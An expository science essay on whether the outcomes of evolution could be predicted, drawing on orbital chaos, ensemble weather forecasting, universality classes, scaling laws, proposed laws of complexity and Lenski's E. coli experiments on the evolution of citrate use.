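In a 2001 talk, *Four Big Questions with Pretty Good Answers*, the physicist Frank Wilczek asks how much of the observed universe the laws of physics could explain. One of his examples is the mass of ordinary matter, more than 99 per cent of which is in protons and neutrons. Physicists can calculate most of that mass from a theory in which the quarks inside these particles have no mass. The mass comes from the energy of the quarks' motion and of the fields that bind them. The calculation uses no historical facts, and it gets the ratios between the masses of many such particles right to about 10 per cent.

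But Wilczek calls the hope of explaining everything in this way "pretentious and ridiculous". He says no law will yield the mechanism by which cells divide or the rhetoric of the Gettysburg Address. No law will yield the number and placement of the planets either. Johannes Kepler thought the spacing of the planets followed from the geometry of the five regular solids. This was reasonable when he knew of only one planetary system, but astronomers have since found others with quite different sizes and shapes. Biologists are still in Kepler's position because they have only one sample of life. As Walker and Davies (2016) point out in *The "Hard Problem" of Life*, this makes it hard to tell its accidental features from those that all life would share.

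Chemistry also depends on historical accidents. The Scientific American post *Historical contingency and the futility of reductionism* repeats a parable by the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, in which a mind that knew every law of physics when life began could have predicted all the elements but not giraffes. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, who wrote the post, adds that such a mind could not have predicted life's building blocks either. Organisms make their proteins from alpha amino acids, yet chemists have found that beta and gamma amino acids, which have extra carbon atoms, can fold into the same kinds of helices and sheets. Jogalekar can think of several reasons why life uses the alpha kind, but suspects he could find as many against it.

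Wilczek suggests that some regularities of the observable universe may be accidents. His example is the density of axions, hypothetical particles that may make up dark matter. In one model, chance set this density early in the universe's history, and it differs in regions too distant for us to see. Astronomers would then find the same density everywhere they looked, much as biologists find nearly the same genetic code in every organism.

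### Planets over millions of years

Astronomers can predict eclipses because small errors in the starting state stay small for centuries. Over millions of years they do not, because the motion of the planets is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow exponentially. Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, estimates that an error of 15 metres in Earth's position becomes 150 metres after 10 million years and keeps growing about tenfold in each further 10 million. After t million years it is

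15 metres × 10^(t/10).

At t = 100 this comes to 150 million kilometres, the distance from Earth to the Sun. Knowing Earth's position a thousand times more precisely, to 1.5 centimetres, would extend the prediction by only 30 million years.

The same problem arises when astronomers calculate backwards. Geologists want to know the past shape of Earth's orbit because it affects the climate and leaves cycles in layers of sediment. Zeebe and Kocken (2024) explain in *Applying Astronomical Solutions and Milanković Forcing in the Earth Sciences* that the best calculations agree back to about 50 million years ago and then diverge. Changing the number of asteroids in the simulation is enough to make them diverge, although the largest asteroids have only about a ten-billionth of the Sun's mass. In one experiment they describe, Zeebe shifted Earth's starting position by tiny amounts, in multiples of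 about 15 centimetres. The size of the shift was not systematically related to how long a run agreed with the reference run, and one run stayed close to it for about 100 million years.

To work out how Earth's orbit changed in the distant past, researchers calculate many possible histories and keep those that match evidence in rocks. This has constrained the orbit back to 66 million years ago, about the time of the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Where calculation alone cannot determine the past, astronomers rely on physical traces, as historians of life do.

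Astronomers have no traces of the future to work from, so they forecast a range of outcomes. Laskar and his colleague Mickaël Gastineau simulated the next 5 billion years 2,501 times, from starting states that all fitted the observations. In about 1 per cent of the runs, Mercury's orbit stretched enough to allow a collision with Venus or the Sun. In one run, the orbits of all four inner planets became unstable. Laskar and Gastineau then ran 201 slight variations on that case, and in 29 of them Mars hit Earth.

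The laws still determine the odds. When Laskar left Einstein's corrections out of the calculation, the chance of a collision within 5 billion years rose from about 1 per cent to about 60 per cent. The odds also depend on what the calculation includes. *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future* (2025) reports that, in several thousand simulations, passing stars made Mercury's orbit 50 to 80 per cent more likely to become unstable. Earth had about a 0.2 per cent chance of being in a collision or leaving the Solar System.

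Since no single run is the right answer, astronomers judge a new method by whether it produces the right spread of outcomes. *Mean-element Parareal* (2026) presents a faster way to run such simulations and compares 16 runs of a billion years each with a standard set. Mercury's maximum eccentricity (a measure of how far an orbit departs from a circle) averaged 0.316 in one set and 0.324 in the other, a difference well within the statistical error.

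The present order of the planets is partly a result of history, because bodies on less stable orbits were lost long ago. For this reason, *Chaos in the Solar System* (2000) concludes that the solar system is old rather than stable.

### Weather forecasts and the right amount of detail

Chaos affects weather forecasts within days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs 51 forecasts at a time, according to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*. One starts from the best available data, and the other 50 start from slightly altered conditions and use slightly altered models. If the temperature passes 30 °C in about 36 of the 51, the forecaster can give a 70 per cent chance of that happening. Such forecasts are reliable if the temperature passes 30 °C on 70 per cent of the occasions when forecasters give that figure. Checking this takes many similar cases, because a single cool day does not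 refute a 70 per cent forecast. Anyone who estimates the probability of intelligence evolving again has no such set of cases, because Earth's history has run only once.

Meteorologists have long put the limit of detailed forecasts at about two weeks. Errors in the smallest movements of air grow fastest and spread to larger ones, so even a nearly perfect measurement would extend the forecast only slightly. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models do not reproduce this effect, and traced both this flaw and much of the models' accuracy to the detail missing from their training data.

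Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the idea on a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables, which represent large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. Models trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than models trained on all the variables at the finest time step. They found a similar pattern in a real weather model, Pangu-Weather. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that moves forward one hour at a time. They think the coarser models learn the average effect of small movements without inheriting their fast-growing errors.

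Even the two-week limit on weather forecasts is now in doubt. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, searched for the starting conditions that would have given an AI model the best forecasts for 2020, and got useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead. They found those conditions with hindsight, and do not yet know whether anyone could find them in time to make a real forecast.

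Leaving out detail may therefore improve forecasts of large features. But the weather models learned which details to ignore from about 40 years of global records, and they still do badly on extremes that those records do not contain. No comparable record exists for the evolution of complex life.

### Universality

In some physical systems, theorists can prove that most details make no difference. This is probably the best reason in physics to expect similar outcomes from different histories.

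If one heats water in a strong sealed vessel, the liquid expands and the vapour above it gets denser. At 374 °C, with the right amount of water, the two become indistinguishable. Physicists call this the critical point. Just below the critical temperature T꜀, the difference in density between liquid and vapour is proportional to

(T꜀ − T)^β,

where β, the critical exponent, is about 0.33. Xenon and carbon dioxide have the same exponent, although their molecules are quite unlike those of water. So do certain magnets, whose magnetism disappears in the same way as they approach a critical temperature of their own. Halving the distance to the critical temperature reduces the difference in density, or the magnetism, to about 80 per cent of its previous value in every one of these materials.

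In the early 1970s, Kenneth Wilson explained why. Far from the critical point, each molecule affects only its near neighbours. Close to the critical point, there are denser and thinner patches of every size, up to the size of the vessel. Wilson's method is to average over small blocks of molecules, treat each block as a single particle, work out how the blocks affect each other, and then repeat this with larger blocks. With each repetition, most details of the original forces matter less. The features that still matter are the number of dimensions of space and the symmetry of whatever is becoming ordered, for example whether the atoms of a magnet can point only up or down or in any direction. Magnets whose atoms can point in any direction have a slightly different exponent, about 0.37. Materials that share an exponent for this reason belong to the same universality class.

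Universality has limits even in physics. The critical temperature is 374 °C for water but about 17 °C for xenon, and calculating it requires knowing about the molecules. The shared exponent also appears only near the critical point.

Goldenfeld and Woese (2010), in *Life is physics*, want biologists to look for universality classes of evolution. They compare life with superconductivity, the flow of electric current without resistance, which occurs in tin, some copper oxides and some compounds of carbon-cage molecules. The general theory of superconductivity depends on a symmetry and needs no particular atoms, though someone who only catalogued these materials might conclude that superconductivity is a matter of chemistry. Because the theory is general, physicists were not surprised to find that the dense quark matter in some collapsed stars is probably superconducting too. Goldenfeld and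 Woese think biologists have mostly studied the one example of life on Earth, and that someone who understood life as a general process would not be surprised to find it on other planets.

They regard classical population genetics as an existing theory of this type, with one class for sexual organisms and one for asexual ones. This seems right, because in many models of reproduction the product Ns (effective population size times selective advantage) determines whether selection or chance decides a gene's fate, whatever the details of the life cycle. Oysters may be an exception. A few parents can produce a large share of the next generation, which requires different mathematics. Ross (2024), in *Explanation in Biology*, includes minimal-model explanations, which leave out details that make no difference, among the main kinds of mathematical explanation in biology.

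The wider hope rests mostly on analogy. Goldenfeld and Woese admit that nobody knows the laws of systems far from equilibrium, such as living things, and that the origin of structures able to evolve remains mysterious. The averaging argument also assumes a very large number of similar units. Newman and Sarkar (2026), in *Biology and Physics*, argue that living matter at the scale of a single cell is not an aggregate of subunits, so it is unclear what one would average over.

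A more basic difficulty is that a universality class predicts little. Evolving populations on two planets might share the same formula for the spread of a mutation, yet only one planet might have nervous systems. Goldenfeld and Woese quote a physicists' maxim, "That which is not forbidden is mandatory". The maxim is a good reason to look for a phenomenon in many places, but it does not indicate how long the phenomenon would take to appear in any one place.

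### Two successful predictions

Theory has sometimes predicted facts about organisms before anyone observed them. Bialek (2015), in *Perspectives on theory at the interface of physics and biology*, starts with Lord Rayleigh's 1907 work on how people locate sounds. The head blocks high-pitched sounds, so they are louder in the nearer ear. Low-pitched sounds have waves longer than the head is wide and pass round it, yet people can locate them too. Rayleigh concluded that people must compare the timing of the waves at the two ears, although most scientists then thought that people could not hear such differences. His experiments confirmed that they could. The smallest time difference that people can use is a few millionths of a second, whereas events in nerve cells typically last about a thousandth of a second.

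Bialek's other example is the genetic code. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that the order of the bases in DNA carries information. Crick later reasoned that cells must contain small "adaptor" molecules, probably at least twenty kinds, that match pieces of the code to amino acids. Both ideas were right. Over the same years, theorists also tried to predict the code itself, but none of the several ingenious codes they devised was the one that cells use.

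### Metabolic rate and body mass

An animal's metabolic rate is the rate at which it uses energy. In the nineteenth century, physiologists expected the resting rate to rise in proportion to surface area, because warm-blooded animals lose heat through their skin. For animals of the same shape, surface area rises as mass to the power 2/3. In 1932 Max Kleiber found a power closer to 3/4. An elephant of 3 tonnes weighs 10,000 times as much as a rat of 300 grams, so it should use

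10,000^(3/4) = 1,000 times as much energy, or 10,000^(2/3) ≈ 464 times as much.

The elephant would use 1/10 as much energy per gram as the rat under the first rule, and about 1/22 as much under the second.

In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived the 3/4 power from the way blood vessels branch. A simplified version goes as follows. Capillaries, the smallest vessels, are about the same size in all mammals, so metabolic rate is proportional to their number, n. If the total cross-section of the vessels stays the same at each branching, the cross-section of the main artery is also proportional to n. If the network fills the body, the length of the main vessels is proportional to n^(1/3). Blood volume is then proportional to n × n^(1/3) = n^(4/3). Blood makes up a roughly constant share of body mass M, so M is also proportional to n^(4/3). Therefore n, and with it metabolic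 rate, is proportional to M^(3/4).

Measurements have not settled whether metabolic rate rises with body mass to the power of 2/3 or 3/4. In 2003 Craig White and Roger Seymour analysed 619 species of mammal, allowing for differences in body temperature and digestion, and found a power of 2/3. Others defended 3/4. The two are hard to tell apart because the rates they predict diverge by a factor of only about two over a 10,000-fold range of mass, and the rates of species of the same mass can differ by more than that. In 2010 Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues found that no single power fits mammals, because the rate rises more steeply with mass among large species than among small ones. John DeLong and colleagues reported in the same year that metabolic rate rises faster than mass among bacteria, and roughly in proportion to it among single-celled organisms with nuclei.

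West, Brown and Enquist also assume that the branching network exists. Their argument gives some reason to expect that large animals with blood vessels would use less energy per gram than small ones in any replay of evolution, but no reason to expect that such animals would evolve.

### The shells of viruses

Many viruses enclose their genes in a roughly spherical shell made from many copies of one protein or a few. The shell usually has the symmetry of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, on which 60 identical units can occupy equivalent positions. In 1962 Donald Caspar and Aaron Klug worked out how larger shells could be built with nearly equivalent positions. Imagine a flat sheet of hexagonal tiles. Replacing 12 of the hexagons with pentagons, evenly spaced, makes the sheet curve and close into a ball. To get from one pentagon to the next, one moves h tiles in a straight line,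 turns by 60 degrees and moves k tiles more. The shell then has 60T proteins, where

T = h² + hk + k².

T is 1 when h = 1 and k = 0. The next values are 3 (from 1 and 1), 4 (from 2 and 0) and 7 (from 2 and 1), then 9, 12 and 13. No whole numbers h and k give 2, 5, 6, 8, 10 or 11, so a shell should never have 120, 300 or 360 proteins.

Polyomaviruses break the rule. Their shells have 72 clusters of protein, arranged as for T = 7. Under the rule, 12 clusters should contain five proteins and 60 should contain six, for a total of 420. In 1982 Ivan Rayment, Caspar and colleagues found that all 72 contain five, for a total of 360. That total would require T = 6, which is not a possible value of T. Reidun Twarock later showed that the arrangement does fit an icosahedral pattern if the tiles can have other shapes.

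*Laws of biological design* (2010) presents the 60T rule as a counterexample to Beatty's thesis, arguing that it is a distinctly biological law even if spherical viruses exist by accident. Polyomaviruses are exceptions to the rule in its original form, though a more general geometrical rule may have none. Either way, if evolution were replayed, we could expect any spherical viruses to have one of the same few designs. The geometry does not determine which designs would be common, or whether there would be viruses.

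### Proposed laws of growing complexity

Several researchers have looked for a law that would cover all of life. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon, who doubted that biology's regularities extend to unlimited new cases, proposed the zero-force evolutionary law. Under this law, diversity and complexity tend to increase in any system with variation and heredity, unless selection or some constraint prevents it. By complexity they mean only how many kinds of parts an organism has, or how much its parts differ, whether or not the differences are useful.

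Identical parts tend to drift apart by chance, because there are many ways for them to differ and only one way for them to stay identical. Suppose an animal has two identical legs, and in each generation the length of each leg changes at random by one unit up or down, independently of the other. The average squared difference between them grows by 2 in each generation, so after 50 generations the legs typically differ by about √100 = 10 units. Leonore Fleming and McShea tested the idea in 2013 on laboratory mutants of fruit flies, which do not face the full force of natural selection, and found them more complex on average than normal flies.

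Martin Barrett, Elliott Sober and colleagues objected in 2012 that random change is itself a cause of evolution. In their view, the true zero-force law is that diversity and complexity stay the same when no evolutionary causes are at work. This is partly a dispute over what to count as a force, and the drift of the two legs is real either way. The greater limitation is that the original law concerns complexity without function, so it gives a reason to expect varied parts in a replay, but not parts that work together like those of an eye or a brain.

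A proposal of 2023 puts function at the centre. The astrobiologist Michael Wong, the mineralogist Robert Hazen and colleagues argued that functional information increases in any system, living or not, in which many configurations undergo selection for some function. If F is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform the function at least as well as a given one, the functional information is

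I = −log₂ F.

There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible RNA strands ten letters long. If one in 1,024 of them binds a certain molecule with at least a given strength, that function has 10 bits of functional information. If only one strand does, it has 20 bits. Wong and Hazen's group applied the idea to minerals as well as to life, since the number of kinds of mineral has grown from a few dozen early in the Solar System's history to nearly 6,000 on Earth today.

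Robert Root-Bernstein, a physiologist, replied in the same journal in 2024 that evolution is not driven towards greater information and complexity. Many parasites, for instance, have lost genes and organs that their ancestors had. Defenders can answer that parasites have become better at being parasites, but that answer shows the law's main weakness, which is that it is hard to say what observation would refute it. Researchers can calculate F for short strands of RNA and a chosen task, but nobody can list all possible organisms or all the functions that might count. The law also does not predict which functions selection will favour.

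Assembly theory, which the chemist Lee Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker developed, starts from objects and asks how many steps it takes to make them. An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, if one can reuse anything already made. The word ABRACADABRA takes seven steps. Six steps add single letters to reach ABRACAD, which passes through ABRA on the way, and the seventh attaches a second copy of ABRA. A complicated molecule might form once by chance, but large numbers of identical copies suggest that something is producing them selectively. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Cronin, Walker and colleagues therefore combined the two quantities. For a collection of N objects in which type i has assembly index aᵢ and occurs nᵢ times, the "assembly" is

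A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1)/N.

A molecule that occurs only once adds nothing to a sample's assembly. In 2021 Cronin's group tested a range of samples with a mass spectrometer, which weighs molecules and their fragments, and found assembly indices above about 15 only in material from living things.

Walker gave part of the motive in an earlier paper with Davies. They worry that if the laws of physics are fixed, a world with life requires a very special starting state or very special laws. They illustrate this with a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes by a fixed rule in which each cell's next value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. A row of three cells has 8 possible states, so rules and starting states together give at most 256 × 8 = 2,048 histories, out of 109,600 conceivable sequences of states without repeats. With four cells,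 the share is below one in ten billion. The mathematics is correct, but almost all the conceivable sequences are disordered, so their absence does not show that life is improbable under fixed laws.

Assembly theory has drawn strong criticism. Hazen and colleagues calculated in 2024 that some ions found in minerals have assembly indices as high as those of large biological molecules. Supporters replied that the index should be measured on separate molecules that exist in many copies, not calculated from the formulas of crystals. Hector Zenil and colleagues argued that the index does no better than standard methods of data compression, which the theory's supporters dispute on mathematical grounds. The biologist Johannes Jaeger concluded in 2024 that the theory has merit but offers no new explanation of evolution or natural selection. His verdict seems fair, because a high index in a sample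 from another planet might be good evidence of something like selection there, but the theory does not predict how often that happens or what it produces.

### The case against any such law

In *Biocosmology*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) argue that these searches must fail. To predict a physical system, a physicist lists all its possible states in advance and uses a fixed law to find the path it will take through them. In their view, biology allows neither step, because evolution keeps creating new possibilities. When fish first evolved a swim bladder, the gas-filled organ that controls their buoyancy, they also created a place where bacteria could live. Before then, nobody could have listed "living in a swim bladder" as a possible state. The only rule they could find for all living things is "The name of the game is getting to exist", which is too general to predict anything.

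Cortês and colleagues anticipate the objection that new things appear in physics too. As the early universe cooled, atomic nuclei formed, and later atoms, each with new kinds of behaviour. But physicists can in principle derive both from one underlying theory whose possible states never change, and Cortês and colleagues see no such theory for biology.

The example from Cortês and colleagues is convincing at a fine level of description but much less so at a coarse one. A microbiologist who heard that some animal had evolved a new sheltered cavity would expect microbes to move in, even if she could not name the species. Weather forecasters can similarly predict a storm without predicting its gusts. Cortês and colleagues also offer an equation for how fast the number of biological possibilities grows, so they do not reject every general quantitative statement about life. Their argument therefore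 leaves open whether intelligence is predictable, as the arrival of some microbe is, or unpredictable, as the arrival of one particular species is.

### A complete physical explanation

Physics can sometimes explain a biological fact fully. Hermida and Ladyman (2025), in *Physical Explanation and the Autonomy of Biology*, discuss a form of cataract that clouds the lenses of children's eyes. The lens contains a protein called γD-crystallin, and some of the mutations that cause the disease change a single building block of it, at position 23. The change hardly alters the protein's shape, but it alters how strongly the molecules stick to one another and how this depends on temperature. The normal protein dissolves better as it gets warmer, while the mutant dissolves less well, so at body temperature it comes out of solution and makes the lens opaque. The forces between the molecules explain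 why children with the mutation get cataracts, and no further biological principle is needed.

The physics explains the cataract in any eye with this mutant protein at this temperature, but not the history that put the protein in human lenses. Other transparent proteins would do, since ducks and crocodiles fill much of the lens with one that also works as an ordinary enzyme.

Hermida and Ladyman, in *Physical explanations in evolutionary biology*, extend the argument to evolution itself. One of their cases is adaptation to deep-sea pressure. Great pressure distorts proteins, and fish counter this with a small molecule called TMAO, which deeper-living fish accumulate in larger amounts. TMAO also makes their body fluids more concentrated. In 2014 Paul Yancey and colleagues calculated that at roughly 8,200 metres the fluids would be as concentrated as seawater, and that below this fish would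 start to take in water. The deepest fish ever filmed, in 2022, was at 8,336 metres. Yet shrimp-like crustaceans live at the bottom of the Mariana Trench, nearly 11,000 metres down. The limit does not apply to them because their body fluids are already about as concentrated as seawater, whereas bony fish inherited more dilute fluids from their ancestors.

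## Experiments that repeat evolution in the laboratory

Bacteria and yeasts can pass through thousands of generations in a few years, so biologists can keep many populations side by side and count how often the same outcome recurs. Gould thought that nobody could ever replay life's tape, and he is still right about the history of animals.

### Ways to rerun evolution

Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) distinguish three experimental designs in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*. In one, the parallel replay, the experimenter founds several populations from one ancestor and keeps them in identical conditions. Any differences that appear between the populations must come from chance, mainly in which mutations arise, in what order, and which survive while still rare.

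In an analytic replay, researchers restart evolution from different points in a population's history. Many microbes survive freezing, so a laboratory can freeze samples of a population every few hundred generations, thaw an old one years later and let it evolve again. If an outcome recurs more often from late samples than from early ones, something that happened in between must have made it more likely.

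In a historical difference experiment, populations first evolve separately, and the experimenter then moves them all to the same new environment to see whether their different histories still matter. This is closer to the version of Gould's thought experiment in which the starting points differ slightly, which Blount and his co-authors think is the version Gould mostly had in mind.

Biochemists can study evolution much further back than frozen samples allow. They compare a protein's sequence in many living species, infer the most probable sequence in the common ancestor, and make DNA that encodes it. Cells then produce the ancient protein, and researchers can test how particular mutations would have affected it hundreds of millions of years ago.

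### Lenski's twelve populations

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Each day someone moves 1 per cent of every culture to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold before the sugar runs out. That is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings a day, or about 2,400 generations a year. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations. The populations began genetically identical except for a harmless marker, and the strain does not exchange genes, so every useful mutation has had to arise during the experiment.

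Lenski's group measures fitness by growing evolved bacteria and their ancestor together for a day. If the evolved bacteria multiply by a factor E and the ancestor by a factor A, the relative fitness is

w = ln E / ln A.

If an evolved strain multiplies 200-fold while its ancestor multiplies 50-fold, its fitness is ln 200/ln 50, or about 1.35. After 50,000 generations the typical population had reached a fitness of about 1.7.

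The twelve populations evolved very similar traits. All became much fitter, grew faster on glucose and evolved larger cells, and ten evolved more tightly coiled DNA. Their genetic changes were less alike. At least three genes changed in all twelve populations and several more changed in many of them, but most genes changed in none. Even when the same gene changed, the exact mutations almost always differed. Half of the populations also evolved much higher mutation rates, and most came to contain two or more types of bacteria that live together. In one population, a type that grows quickly on glucose has coexisted since before generation 6,000 with a type that survives better once the glucose is gone, partly by feeding on dead cells.

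After 2,000 generations on glucose, the bacterial populations had similar fitness on that sugar, but the changes in their growth on maltose and lactose varied about a hundred times more from one population to another. Michael Travisano, Lenski and colleagues then took one clone from each population, founded three new populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve on maltose for 1,000 generations. The clones differed greatly in fitness on maltose at the start, but their descendants differed much less, so selection had erased most of the effect of history on this trait.

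Larger experiments have also found that fitness evolves more repeatably than the mutations behind it. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* describes 115 *E. coli* populations that evolved for 2,000 generations at 42.2 °C, about five degrees warmer than their ancestor was used to. All of them improved. They acquired more than 1,000 different mutations, but most of these seemed to affect either the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA or a protein that stops the copying. In an experiment with yeast grown in a low-sulfate medium, 15 of the 16 sequenced clones had extra copies of the same sulfate transporter gene, and the sixteenth had mutations within that gene. The number of copies ranged from 2 to 16, and the duplicated stretch of DNA began and ended in a different place in each clone.

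Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 such studies of 17 species and found that fitness usually evolved in parallel, while the underlying traits and genes diverged more. Even broad outcomes sometimes differed. When Sinéad Collins and Graham Bell grew five populations of algae with extra carbon dioxide, the populations responded in two very different ways.

Early fitness can also be a poor guide to which lineage will survive. In one of Lenski's populations, a lineage that was fitter early on later died out, and a less fit rival took over. Restarts from the frozen samples showed that this was more than luck. The eventual winners won because they were more likely to acquire further mutations of large benefit.

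### The evolution of citrate use

One population departed sharply from the other eleven. The medium contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. *E. coli* can process citrate inside the cell but cannot take it up when oxygen is present, a trait microbiologists use to help identify the species. Citrate was in the flasks by historical accident. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) recounts that Bernard Davis added it to a medium in the 1940s to help penicillin kill bacteria, and later laboratories kept his recipe.

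On 25 January 2003 a member of the laboratory, Tim Cooper, noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the rest. Every earlier case had turned out to be contamination, so the laboratory discarded the culture and restarted the population from its sample from generation 33,000. Within three weeks the new culture was cloudy too. Tests showed that the bacteria were *E. coli*, carried mutations found only in this population and were living on citrate.

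Blount searched the frozen samples and found the first weak citrate users at generation 31,500, when they made up about 0.5 per cent of the population. Their share rose to 19 per cent and then fell to about 1 per cent, probably because a competitor had become better at using glucose. Stronger citrate users then evolved, and the population grew severalfold.

Citrate use had evolved only once, after more than 30,000 generations. The cause might have been an extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time. An ordinary change of one DNA letter could not explain the delay, because each population had produced billions of mutations in a genome of 4.6 million letters, so nearly every such change had already occurred many times. Alternatively, the trait might have depended on earlier mutations that this population happened to have accumulated. In that case, samples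 from later generations should evolve citrate use again more often than samples from earlier ones. If the cause was a single rare mutation, the starting generation should make no difference.

In 2008 Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski published three sets of restarts. In one, 72 populations evolved in the usual medium for about 3,700 generations. In the other two, they spread cells on plates where citrate was the only food and waited 59 or 45 days for colonies. None of the starting clones could use citrate. The table shows how many cultures were started from clones of each generation and how many of those evolved citrate use.

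| Restarts | Generations 0–15,000 | Generations 20,000–30,000 | Generations 30,500–32,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving populations | 0 of 12 | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Plates, smaller set | 0 of 40 | 0 of 150 | 5 of 150 |
| Plates, larger set | 0 of 800 | 4 of 1,200 | 4 of 800 |

If the starting generation made no difference, the probability of results leaning this far towards late samples would be 0.9 per cent in the evolving populations, 0.07 per cent in the smaller set of plates and 8 per cent in the larger set. The combined probability is below 0.01 per cent. The larger set gave the weakest evidence mainly because one clone from generation 20,000 produced two of the set's eight mutants. The pattern implies that at least one enabling mutation had arisen by generation 20,000.

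How much the enabling mutations helped is less certain. The researchers tested 8.4 trillion ancestral cells and found no citrate users. When the expected number of events is 3, the probability of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, so the ancestor's mutation rate was probably below

3 / (8.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation.

The estimated mutation rate for clones with the enabling mutations was 6.6 × 10⁻¹³, based on only two mutants in 280 cultures. The increase could therefore be about twofold or much larger. Either way, the trait remained improbable, since only 13 of the 980 cultures from the latest samples evolved it. The enabling mutations had not raised mutation rates in general, because the ancestor and the later clones gained an unrelated trait, the ability to use the sugar arabinose, at the same rate.

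According to *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012), sequencing traced the change to a duplicated stretch of DNA that placed a silent citrate transporter gene next to a switch that is active in oxygen. A later mutation turned on a second transporter, which recovers a substance that the cell gives up in exchange for citrate. A strain given just these two mutations can use citrate fully. Yet *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* notes that evolution apparently could not take this short route without earlier enabling mutations.

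Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, traced much of the delay to competition. Weak citrate use was slightly beneficial in the ancestor, but these mutants could not keep up with rivals whose mutations greatly improved growth on glucose. As the population adapted to glucose, weak citrate use became harmful. It became slightly beneficial again after further mutations, some of which seem to have adapted the bacteria to acetate, a by-product of glucose metabolism. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* adds that large improvements had become rare by then, so the weak citrate users could persist long enough to improve. The outcome therefore depended on the bacteria's competitors as well as their own genes.

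### The objection from direct selection

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that the long wait was "an artifact of the experimental conditions". They obtained 46 independent citrate users, some after as few as 12 generations. In one set of experiments citrate was the only food. In the others the bacteria received enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations, then had only citrate for the rest of the week, until the next transfer. The mutants they sequenced had extra copies of the same two transporter genes, and in the strong citrate users the citrate transporter gene had acquired a new switch. Strains that lacked this gene never evolved the ability to use citrate.

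Most of their mutants came from another strain, K-12. They also tested the ancestor of Lenski's populations, and 6 of its 12 flasks produced citrate users within nine weeks. Five of those six had received glycerol, and the other had received glucose, as in Lenski's medium. The ancestor grows poorly on succinate, which the cell exchanges for citrate. Minnich and Hovde (2025) note in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that strains of its type need an extra mutation.

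Blount and colleagues replied in 2018 that these mutants had required prolonged and intense selection for that one ability. In Lenski's flasks, fresh glucose arrives every day, so a cell that can barely use citrate gains little. In the 2016 experiments, such a cell's competitors could not grow for several days each week. The weekly cycles may also explain why the ancestor succeeded there after failing on Blount's plates, since one useful mutation could spread before the next arose.

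Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed that *E. coli* can evolve citrate use readily under the right conditions. This does not undermine Blount's result, because he compared early and late samples in the same conditions and found a difference. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* reported in 2020 that the other eleven populations had still not evolved the trait after 70,000 generations, and Minnich and Hovde knew of no new case by 2025. The same bacterium can therefore evolve the same trait in weeks or fail to do so for decades, depending on how often it is fed. Forecasting a replay of evolution on a planetary scale would require comparable information about environments, which is much harder to get.

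### Epistasis and resurrected proteins

Enabling mutations work through epistasis, which means that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are already present. Let w₀ be the fitness of the starting type, w_A and w_B its fitness with mutation A or B alone, and w_AB its fitness with both. The epistasis between A and B is

ε = (w_AB − w_A) − (w_B − w₀).

When ε is zero, mutation B has the same effect with or without mutation A. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* points out that if this were true of all mutations, later changes would not depend on earlier ones and there would be no meaningful contingency.

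The biologist John Maynard Smith compared protein evolution to a game in which players turn one word into another by changing one letter at a time, with a real word at every step: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. The four letters can be changed in 24 orders, but only this one uses ordinary English words throughout. Changing WORE to WERE is allowed, but the player then cannot reach GENE without undoing that change.

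Gong, Suchard and Bloom (*Stability-mediated epistasis constrains the evolution of an influenza protein*, 2013) tested whether proteins behave in this way by rebuilding every intermediate along a path of 39 mutations that an influenza protein had taken. They also put each mutation into the original protein by itself. Several were harmful there, although the virus had acquired them without loss of fitness. These mutations made the protein less stable, and stabilising mutations had come before them or with them. To use invented numbers, if a protein needs a stability of at least 5 and the original has 6, a mutation that lowers stability by 2 is fatal, but it becomes harmless once another mutation has added 2.

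This kind of contingency does not necessarily make evolution unpredictable. If the enabling mutation is likely, most populations will acquire it and then take the same next step. The title of a 2024 paper, *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism and frequent historical contingency*, describes this combination.

Joseph Thornton's laboratory at the University of Chicago has studied epistasis over much longer periods, including in a family of receptors through which steroid hormones act. Part of each receptor attaches to a particular DNA sequence, and in one ancient lineage this part evolved to recognise a new sequence. In 2017 Tyler Starr, Lora Picton and Thornton resurrected the ancestral version and tested the 160,000 (20⁴) possible combinations of the 20 amino acids at four positions that help to determine which DNA it recognises.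 Hundreds of them recognised the new sequence at least as well as the combination that had evolved. All of these depended on enabling mutations elsewhere in the protein, though not always on the ones that occurred in history. Many combinations could recognise the old DNA sequence, and the one that evolution started from also affected which new solutions it could easily reach.

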